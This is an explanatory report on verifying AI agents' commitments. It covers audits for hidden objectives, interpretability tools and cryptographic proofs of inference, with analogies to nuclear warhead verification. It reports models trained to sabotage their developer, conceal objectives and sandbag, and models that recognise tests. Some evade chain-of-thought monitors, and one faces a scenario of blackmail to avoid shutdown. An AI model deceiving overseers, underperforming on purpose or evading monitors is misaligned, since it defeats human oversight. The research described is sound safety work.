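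Agents may be willing to bind themselves when the rules allow it. In *CoopEval* (2026), language models proposed contracts to one another and voted on them, and one well-designed proposal was often enough to get every agent to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. But the experiment's rules made accepted contracts binding. Rivals outside a laboratory would need a court, a smart contract or some other mechanism that neither could override.

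The fourth condition limits how much an agent can delegate. Glass points out that a practical program today would probably send the rival's code to an AI model and act on the model's summary. The program's decisions would then depend mostly on the model, which nobody can read. A program without a model is easier to check, but it can only follow rules that its owner wrote in advance. Such rules are enough for paying 30 on a fixed date, but they are much less useful in an unforeseen crisis, when the agent would have to make the decision itself.

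## Searching a neural network for a hidden objective

When an AI agent has to decide for itself in a crisis, its rival must judge the neural network that will make the decision. Even if the rival has every weight and can run the network as often as it likes, it won't know what the network would do in situations the rival hasn't tested.

### Why the weights are not enough

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which researchers used in several of the experiments below, has about 70 billion weights. These are numbers, and they include no readable instruction such as "in period two, pay 30". The network converts text into long lists of numbers called activations and transforms them through dozens of layers of arithmetic. It then scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly every weight contributes to every answer, so an inspector cannot pick out the ones that hold an aim and read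 them separately.

An aim may also affect behaviour only in certain circumstances. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Anthropic's model Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. On most tests with unrelated work, these versions did no more harm than ordinary ones, so an inspector who gave them only such work might have found nothing wrong.

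Auditors cannot try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible messages of 20 tokens. Random sampling is a poor substitute. If a model misbehaves on one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random requests has a 90 per cent chance of missing the misbehaviour. Auditors therefore look for clues to the model's objective and use them to decide where to test.

### The 2025 blind audit

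Researchers use auditing games to measure how well auditors can find hidden objectives. They hide something in a model and ask other people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Developers often train a language model with a second network, the reward model, which scores the language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. Training pushes the language model towards high scores. Reward models make systematic mistakes, called biases. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude the hidden objective of exploiting these biases, whether or not this helped the user.

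*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original researchers gave a model a hidden objective. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, then trained it to act on most of them and to conceal its objective. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. To win the auditing game, an auditor had to name the one motive behind all of the model's odd habits.

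Both the original researchers and the replicators left a few biases out of the second stage of training. The replicated model exploited those biases too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams who did not know the objective examined the original model, and three of them found it. Some of the useful methods relied only on what the model wrote. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2 per cent of the samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4 per cent when they had it continue a third-person description of the assistant. Auditors also used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features a person can try to label. These helped mainly by leading the auditor back to the documents that had implanted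 the objective.

AI auditors later played the same game. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, report that a single AI auditor won 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many auditors in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. The most important tools were interpretability methods, which help work out what activations represent, and a search engine for the training data. These percentages may be too high, because the researchers also used this game to develop the auditors.

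The success of three teams out of four does not establish a general detection rate for hidden objectives. Even if the teams were a random sample of auditors facing this one model, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate would run from 19 to 99 per cent. The game also included no models without a hidden objective, so it did not measure how often auditors would wrongly accuse one. Results depend heavily on the model. In the replication, which used Llama 3.3 70B, having the model write as someone other than the assistant revealed almost nothing once the model had been trained to resist questions.

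### Larger audits, and whether machines do them better

AuditBench, published in February 2026, used 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country, and trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

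With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used another model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, and did not examine activations. Tools that examined activations helped the agent with some models but reduced its success with others, partly because they produced false leads.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Every model in the set had a hidden behaviour, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

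In April, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reported a method that outperformed all the others on AuditBench. The method adds a small set of trained weights that makes a model report the behaviours it has learned, so an inspector would need to be able to modify the model. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026), from August, cautions that success on implanted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. An aim that a developer trains in quickly and separately may leave clearer traces than one that arises during ordinary training.

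In the January 2026 audit, Treutlein and colleagues mixed their three Claude saboteurs with two ordinary models and gave all five to a human researcher who did similar work before Anthropic's real releases. An AI auditor had already held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. The researcher classified all five correctly within two hours, and he put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm the company above 97 per cent.

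The AI auditor's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had nearly always noticed the sabotage when summarising individual conversations, but it lost these findings when it condensed thousands of summaries into one report. The two ordinary models made the task harder because they also misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic had released. All three saboteurs would have stood out if compared with a released model.

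There is no good evidence yet that AI auditors do better than people. In the 2025 game, most human teams won, while most AI runs lost. In the January audit, a person succeeded where the AI's report failed, though he could hardly have read enough conversations to find the evidence unaided. AuditBench did not test human teams, and AI models stronger than Haiku 4.5 would probably score higher. So far, the best results have come from having an AI search widely and a person read its most suspicious findings.

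### What interpretability can read

An inspector who has a model's weights can examine the model's activations while it runs. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes a method called the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

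Let *h* be the activations at one layer while the model processes one token, and let *h*<sub>final</sub> be the activations at the last layer for that token or a later one. The researchers measure how a small change in *h* would change *h*<sub>final</sub>. They then average over many tokens in a thousand texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*.

To read a new activation with the lens, the researchers multiply it by *J* and apply the model's last step, which gives every token a score. Averaging *J* over many texts separates the model's general readiness to talk about something from effects specific to a single text. When the researchers asked a Claude model to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the request or the answer.

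The lens also picked up signs of hidden aims. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, like the one in the 2025 audit, it showed "reward" and "bias". In another model that tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Such words would be good clues for an auditor. But two models are only a demonstration, and an inspector would also want to know how often "secretly" appears when a harmless model does something like plan a surprise party.

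Gurnee and colleagues call their lens imperfect. In its basic form, it covers only single-token concepts, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens can read. When the researchers suppressed that part, the model could still speak fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it did worse at more complex reasoning. A trained habit that needs no deliberation might therefore never appear in the lens's readings.

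A second method, from May 2026, produces whole sentences. Anthropic trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A closer reconstruction indicates a better description. The company then tested these natural language autoencoders on the hidden-motive game, without giving the auditor the training data. The auditor won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with them, and less than 3 per cent with other tools.

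That improvement is useful to a rival that cannot get the training data, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts on a model known to have a hidden motive. The descriptions can also be wrong. Some mention phrases that were never in the text, which is easy to check, but a false statement about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch. Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means.

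Both methods detect only what a model is representing at a particular moment. To learn what it would do in circumstances that have not arisen, the inspector still has to think of those circumstances and put the model in them.

### Models that recognise tests

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models can do this. Some models write that they may be in a test, so an evaluator can count how often this happens, but the count misses any suspicion a model does not write down.

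Anthropic used its autoencoders to look for these unspoken suspicions. One test checked whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files. The descriptions of its activations showed signs that it recognised a test in 16 per cent of cases, though it never mentioned this in its answers. The figure was 26 per cent on a standard set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. In another test, Claude could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. It sometimes declined without voicing suspicion, while the description of its activations read: "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

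The exact percentages are uncertain because the descriptions can be wrong. The difference between the figures for tests and real use is harder to dismiss, since the same method produced both.

Gurnee and colleagues found cases in which a model behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during some tests, and when the researchers removed the corresponding activations, malicious tendencies sometimes appeared that had been hidden before. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but good results in tests like these are partly due to that recognition.

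### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning can be very good evidence of a hidden objective. During the audit, one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and then that it might be being tested.

An inspector learns much less from reasoning with nothing suspicious in it, and the value of such reasoning as evidence seems to be falling. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its system card for the model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, treats monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about misbehaviour. Astra's monitorability was lower than that of earlier models on OpenAI's standard evaluations.

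OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When evaluators told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

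These failures came mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI says Astra is better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is reassuring only if the flags do not depend much on written reasoning, because a model that revealed less of its misbehaviour in that reasoning would also draw fewer flags. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

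Future model designs could make written reasoning even less informative. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune quotes were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. If other companies take the technique further, models might eventually do all their reasoning in activations, and inspectors would depend on tools like the Jacobian lens.

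### A model prepared for inspection

In most of these audits, a company examined its own model. Inspectors from a rival would face a developer that chose the model, knew which tools they were likely to use and might want them to fail.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) came closest to this situation. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests although they could do better, and three were harmless. The inspectors had all the weights, 160 person-hours and one small model they knew to be clean. The preparing team could adapt its models, including the harmless ones, to mislead the inspectors.

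The inspectors classified one model out of five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but lost confidence in their earlier correct verdict on the other sandbagger and finished with two out of five correct.

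The table arranges the audits roughly by how much the developers did to mislead the auditors.

| Audit | Preparation against auditors | Hidden behaviour found | Clean models accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | None | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 |
| Marks and colleagues | Training to conceal the objective | 1 model, by 3 of 4 teams | Not tested |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Training not to confess | 58.0% of 896 runs | Not tested |
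| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Models prepared to mislead inspectors | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | As above, but inspectors could train the models | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 |

The audits differ in too many other ways for the table to isolate the effect of preparation. A practice round of the sandbagging game is better evidence, because the preparing team made only a token effort to deceive. The inspectors' simplest methods mostly worked in that round, though they missed one sandbagger. But the two rounds involved only one team of inspectors and a total of ten models, which is too few to establish a failure rate. Taylor and colleagues say that their set-up represents a malicious developer, and that sandbagging that arises by accident might be easier to detect.

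A real rival could train its models to defeat tools that read activations, which the rules of the game barred the preparing team from doing. One such tool, a simple deception detector, flagged a sandbagging model that the inspectors missed. They gave the detector little weight because it had also raised false alarms.

Training a model on a single correct answer from a test worked better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Both sandbaggers then showed their full ability on that test, but some harmless models improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. This may not matter to an inspector who only wants to know what a model can do. The method doesn't help much with verifying intentions, because the inspector would need to know the right behaviour in advance, and the training would produce a different agent from the one the rival is using.

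An unreliable audit can still prevent a war. In the second worked example, B expects 130 from attacking now, while peace brings it 100 in the first period and whatever A hands over in the second. Suppose a neural network will decide for A in the second period. If it is honest it pays a promised sum *x*, and if it is dishonest it leaves B with 20. When B thinks the network is honest with probability *q*, it prefers peace if

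100 + *qx* + 20(1 − *q*) ≥ 130.

A expects 50 from war, so it will promise no more than 50. Even with that promise, B will keep the peace only if it thinks the chance of honesty is at least one third. If B starts at 30 per cent, it attacks. Suppose B can use an audit that exposes 58 per cent of dishonest networks, as the best tool did on AuditBench, and wrongly accuses 20 per cent of honest ones, a figure invented for this example. A clean result raises B's estimate to 45 per cent, and a promise of 43 is then enough to keep the peace.

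If A's developers can prepare a dishonest network to pass as often as an honest one, a clean result leaves B's estimate at 30 per cent, and B attacks. The first phase of the sandbagging game went even worse for the inspectors, because the only model to pass was a sandbagger. An honest A would suffer too, because passing an audit would no longer distinguish it from a dishonest one.

Better tools may not always solve this problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can alter a model so that no feasible testing distinguishes it from a clean one. For certain learning methods based on random features, this holds even when the inspector has the weights and training data. Companies don't train large language models by those methods, so the second result does not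 directly cover them, but it does show that full access doesn't guarantee detection in general. A rival able to make such a change could break a promise undetected, and under Duclaux and colleagues' theorem, undetectable deviations make a promise worthless.

Judging by the audits, an inspector should ask for the weights, the training data, permission to train the model, and enough time for people to follow up on the automated findings. A rival that agreed to all this would hand over a working copy of its agent and the means to improve it. The inspector's verdict would apply only to the copy it had examined.

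## Proving that the inspected system is the one that acts, without giving away its secrets

Suppose B examines a copy of A's neural network and concludes that it would keep A's promise to pay 30. A could still leave the decision to a different network. Nisan Stiennon raises this objection in an exchange included in *Proof of Collusion*, an essay about cooperation between AI systems. In his example, a dishonest agent writes DUPOC, the program that cooperates only if it can prove that its rival will, and presents it as its own source code. The agent then defects while the rival cooperates.

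The formal games did not allow this. Outside a game, B needs evidence that the copy matches the network now in use, and that A will not replace that network before period two. Nuclear scientists have worked since the 1980s on the similar problem of showing that a sealed container holds a real warhead.

### Is there a warhead in the container?

American and Russian treaties limited missiles, submarines and bombers, and inspectors counted warheads only through the vehicles that carried them. A future treaty might also cover warheads in storage, or require governments to dismantle them. A government that wanted to cheat could then dismantle dummies and keep the real weapons. Inspectors can't look inside the warheads to check, because warhead designs are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

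*The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, by Yan and Glaser, reviews the two main approaches. (This is Alexander Glaser of Princeton University, not Charles Glaser, who writes about the intentions of great powers.) In one, the attribute approach, the two sides agree on properties that any warhead should have. A Russian device demonstrated at Sarov in 2009 checked for the presence of plutonium, a plutonium mass above 2 kilograms, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. The weakness of this approach is that the host also knows the thresholds, and therefore which fakes would pass.

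The template approach compares each item with a reference warhead, usually by the gamma rays they give off. This is harder to fool and may not take much data. The best-known American system uses only 16 numbers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020).

Both approaches have relied on an information barrier, a device that takes secret measurements, keeps them inside and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector that the green light is accurate. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, think the crucial questions are who supplies the device and who holds it last before the inspection. Most projects have concluded that the host would supply it. The inspector then has to worry about hidden switches,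 and cannot take the device away afterwards because it has handled secrets. The paper suggests that the inspector could supply the device instead. The host would run the tests, take the device apart to check it, and only then release the results.

Even a perfect barrier cannot show that the reference item is real. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out that a host's declared items could all match one another and still be no different from an empty container. Inspectors could choose the reference item, called the "golden warhead", at random from missiles on duty, since a state is unlikely to fit dummies to missiles it relies on. The inspectors would then have to guard it for as long as inspections continued.

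### A comparison that measures no secrets

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a comparison in which nobody measures anything secret. They developed the idea in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

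They explain it with marbles. Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to show Bob that both hold the same number without revealing it. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If Bob counts the same total in both, the bags must have held the same number, but he cannot tell how many marbles came from the bags.

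The warhead version replaces the marbles with neutrons. In outline, it has five steps.

1. The two sides agree on a number *N*, the count that each detector would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
2. Out of the inspector's sight, the host prepares two sets of detectors. Each set already holds the negative of the reference warhead's image, so that negative and image together come to *N* at every point.
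3. The inspector decides at random which set to use with the reference and which with the item under inspection.
4. The host exposes both objects to neutrons, and the detectors add the new image to the negative.
5. Both sides read the detectors. If every count is *N*, apart from random noise, the inspector accepts the item.

If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees a flat grey picture that she could have predicted, so she learns nothing about the design. A host with a fake would have to guess her choice in step 3, and would be right half the time. If the test always exposes a mismatch, the host's chance of getting through five rounds is about 3 per cent. Checking many items together is more efficient. Philippe, Barak and Glaser calculate that a host hiding one fake among 25 items has a 96 per cent chance of being caught in a single pass.

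In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes, placed under a hood as stand-ins for warheads. They compared one identical pattern and four altered ones with the reference, using seven detectors and a beam from one direction. The method confirmed identical items and could pick out significantly different ones. The experiment demonstrated the principle but was far from an inspection of a real weapon.

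Marleau and colleagues doubt that the cryptographic idea carries over well to warhead inspection. A computer can repeat a proof thousands of times, but each neutron measurement might take tens of minutes to hours. Honest mistakes can also give away secrets. If the warhead is slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges show up in the picture. Small errors that are invisible in one inspection could add up over many.

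Inspecting AI agents would be easier than inspecting warheads in some ways, because inspectors can compare two files exactly and repeat the comparison with little effort. However, A can swap one network for another far more easily than a government can swap warheads. B also faces a version of the golden warhead problem, since a match shows only that the network in use is the one B examined, and B may have misjudged it. B could at least take its copy from a machine chosen at random among those already doing A's work.

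### Linking the copy to the running system

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file. Any change to the file gives a different number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same number. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed fingerprinting a weapon system's software after an inspection so that later inspectors could tell whether anyone had changed it. If B fingerprints the weights it examined and gets the same number from the weights on A's machine, the two files are identical. But A might calculate the number from one file and run another.

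Hardware attestation addresses this gap. A chip in the machine contains a secret key that the chip's manufacturer installed. When the machine loads software, the chip computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with the key. B then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The signature is evidence that a machine with a genuine chip loaded that software.

B then has to trust the manufacturer, which is difficult if the manufacturer is in A's country. The chip is also in A's building, where A can try to tamper with it. Stiennon suggests that secure chips, protected start-up software and audits of chip factories could together prove that the agent that acts is the one that was inspected, but nobody has tested this between hostile states.

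B can also recompute some of A's outputs on a machine it trusts. The same network can give slightly different results on different hardware, because computers round numbers and may add them in different orders. *DiFR* (2025) therefore uses a statistical test. The inspector compares each token in A's output with her own calculation, and checks whether the differences are too large to come from rounding. This can expose the wrong weights or a less precise version of the right ones. The inspector doesn't have to take away a copy of the weights to do this. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a customer rechecks selected parts of a company's computation inside a protected area of a chip.

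Suppose B rechecks 1 per cent of A's outputs, chosen at random after A has committed to them, and a recheck always exposes a substitute network. If A uses the substitute *k* times, B catches it with probability

1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>.

The chance of detection is 63 per cent if the substitute is used 100 times and 95 per cent if it is used 300 times, but only 1 per cent if it is used once. Sampling therefore works well against a company that quietly serves its customers a cheaper model, but poorly against a betrayal, because A can use the inspected network for years and the substitute once, for the decision that matters.

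B could instead demand a check of every important decision before it takes effect. For example, a simple program could hold the 30 and ignore any instruction without proof that the inspected network had issued it.

Such a proof can be purely mathematical. A commits to its weights by publishing something like a fingerprint of them. It then proves that those weights produce a particular output from a particular input, and B can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also reveals nothing about the weights.

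Until recently these proofs were practical only for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests in which an earlier system needed 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the processing of 4,096 tokens by a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that has handled a model with 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the weights, but by default its proof covers only one token of the reply.

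Both systems first convert the network to whole-number arithmetic so that its results are exactly repeatable. This changes the network's outputs; in Solberg's tests, the converted model's top-ranked next token matched the original's 86.3 per cent of the time. B would therefore have to audit the converted network, and A would have to use it for real decisions.

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) reduce the work by proving only part of each computation. They split one run of a 70-billion-weight model into 163 pieces, committed to the results passed between them, and proved five. The first and last pieces were always included and the other three were chosen at random, so a single false piece in the middle would have had a 1.9 per cent chance of being selected. Raising the chance of catching the same fault to 95 per cent would take 160 independent audits. They also show that the inspected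 party can easily avoid the check if it has any influence over which pieces the inspector selects.

| Method | Whom B has to trust | Extra cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Whoever reads the file from A's machine | Minutes at most | No practical limit |
| Attestation | The chip's manufacturer, and guards against tampering | Little extra computing | Whatever runs on chips that support it |
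| Rechecking 1% of outputs | The rechecking machine, and the record of outputs | About 1% more computing | Whatever B's machine can run |
| Proof of sampled pieces (Lim and Yong) | The cryptography, its set-up and the source of random choices | 21 minutes for one run | 70 billion weights |
| Proof of the whole computation (Solberg) | The cryptography and the software that checks it | 41 to 50 times the original computation | 32 billion weights; 400.7 billion in FlashProve |

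### What can change after the inspection

A fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover the agent's instructions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's cooperative and deceptive agents would all have had the same fingerprint, so B would need to fingerprint the instructions too.

Memory is more awkward because it changes constantly, even without tampering. A could log everything the agent stores and prove that each decision used the latest version, but B would then have to judge every new entry. Tools change too, and an agent that B judged safe when it could only send messages may be dangerous once A connects it to a weapon.

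Further training changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint. B will see that the weights have changed but not whether the change matters, and may have to repeat the whole audit. Proofs about training are less advanced than proofs about use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models with up to 13 billion weights. Proving the covered work for a 512-token sample on the largest model took 131 seconds, after a commitment that took about two minutes per billion weights. Such a proof can show that A followed a declared procedure, but that procedure might still have changed what the agent will do.

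None of these methods shows that A has no other agents, just as the INF inspections did not reveal the SS-23s in East Germany. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes compute accounting, in which inspectors compare how much work a country's chips could have done with how much the country has declared. If the declared work uses nearly all the capacity, little is left for secret projects or faking records.

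This is more useful for detecting secret training than for detecting an agent run in secret. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, but a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits in the memory of two large graphics processors. No inspectorate could be confident of finding two processors in a country the size of the United States or China.

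Even complete evidence about A's current system would not stop A from replacing it later. If A replaces its network in period two of the second worked example, attestation will reveal the change promptly, but by then B will be too weak to do much about it. Solving the commitment problem requires something that prevents the replacement, such as hardware that will not release the money to any other software.

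### What a rival learns from the weights

The American inspectors at Votkinsk took home measurements of missile canisters, but if B's inspectors took home an agent's weights, B would have the agent itself. B could then use it, or train it further for its own purposes, without paying to develop it.

B could also search the copy for A's lowest acceptable offer and for inputs that make the agent malfunction. A would not know about this search, whereas thousands of strange requests to the live agent would probably attract attention. If relations got worse, A could not take back the copy or what B had learned from it. Conditional disclosure would not protect A, because nothing would limit what B did with a copy on its own computers.

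A could keep its weights secret and let B test the agent through proofs. The AI auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment held about 2,100 conversations. If each fitted into 4,096 tokens, Sable would take about 54 hours on one graphics processor to prove that a committed 32-billion-weight model had produced all the answers. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, this would cost about $134. B would then know that every answer came from the same network.

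The agent's answers can still reveal A's bargaining limits. To avoid this, A and B could agree on a test and have A prove only the overall result, for example that the agent kept its promise in at least 2,090 of the 2,100 conversations. Marleau and colleagues note that zero-knowledge methods can in principle confirm the result of any computation, though they require a lot of computation themselves. A could use the same approach to prove the result of a tool that reads the agent's activations. But B would have to choose its tests without seeing how the agent responded to earlier ones, and human auditors have usually found hidden objectives by following up on odd answers.

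Small leaks also add up. Solberg estimates that Sable's proofs, which are not zero-knowledge, would expose a secret set of weights after about 20,000 uses, enough for nine audits of this size. Even FlashProve has to make a new commitment after at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

### Can better monitoring prevent a deal?

In his 2026 article, Daley argues that better monitoring can narrow the range of agreements both sides would accept. His example is a treaty under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size and let monitors check the chips. Although his example involves governments monitoring data centres rather than agents reading each other's weights, the reasoning applies to both.

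Monitors with better tools can detect more violations, but they can also infer more from the same records. Routine reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers are. The inspected side must also consider what future AI systems could extract from data the monitors keep. It therefore hands over less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Sceptics on the other side use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected side more worried about spying.

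In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal could collapse if the monitoring side's analysts learned to get more information from the same inspections.

But inspectors don't need to collect most of this information. Daley calls the necessary property filterability, which means that the evidence of compliance should be technically separate from everything else, and that the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Zero-knowledge proofs are the purest example, because the proof doesn't contain the secret, so better analysis can't extract it.

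This works well for exact claims, such as "this output came from those weights" or "this chip did no more than the permitted amount of work". It helps much less with intentions. To prove that a network will pay 30 whatever happens, A would have to cover every input the network might receive, and nobody can yet do this for a large model. B's sceptics can fairly object that a narrow proof doesn't settle their real question, and ask for the weights after all.

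Daley himself regards it as conjecture that filterability could hold up against a hostile government, which could combine the treaty data with satellite images, power use and hiring records. He recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, and measure what the methods leak with repeated use. Scientists from many countries spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI will need much shorter rounds of testing.
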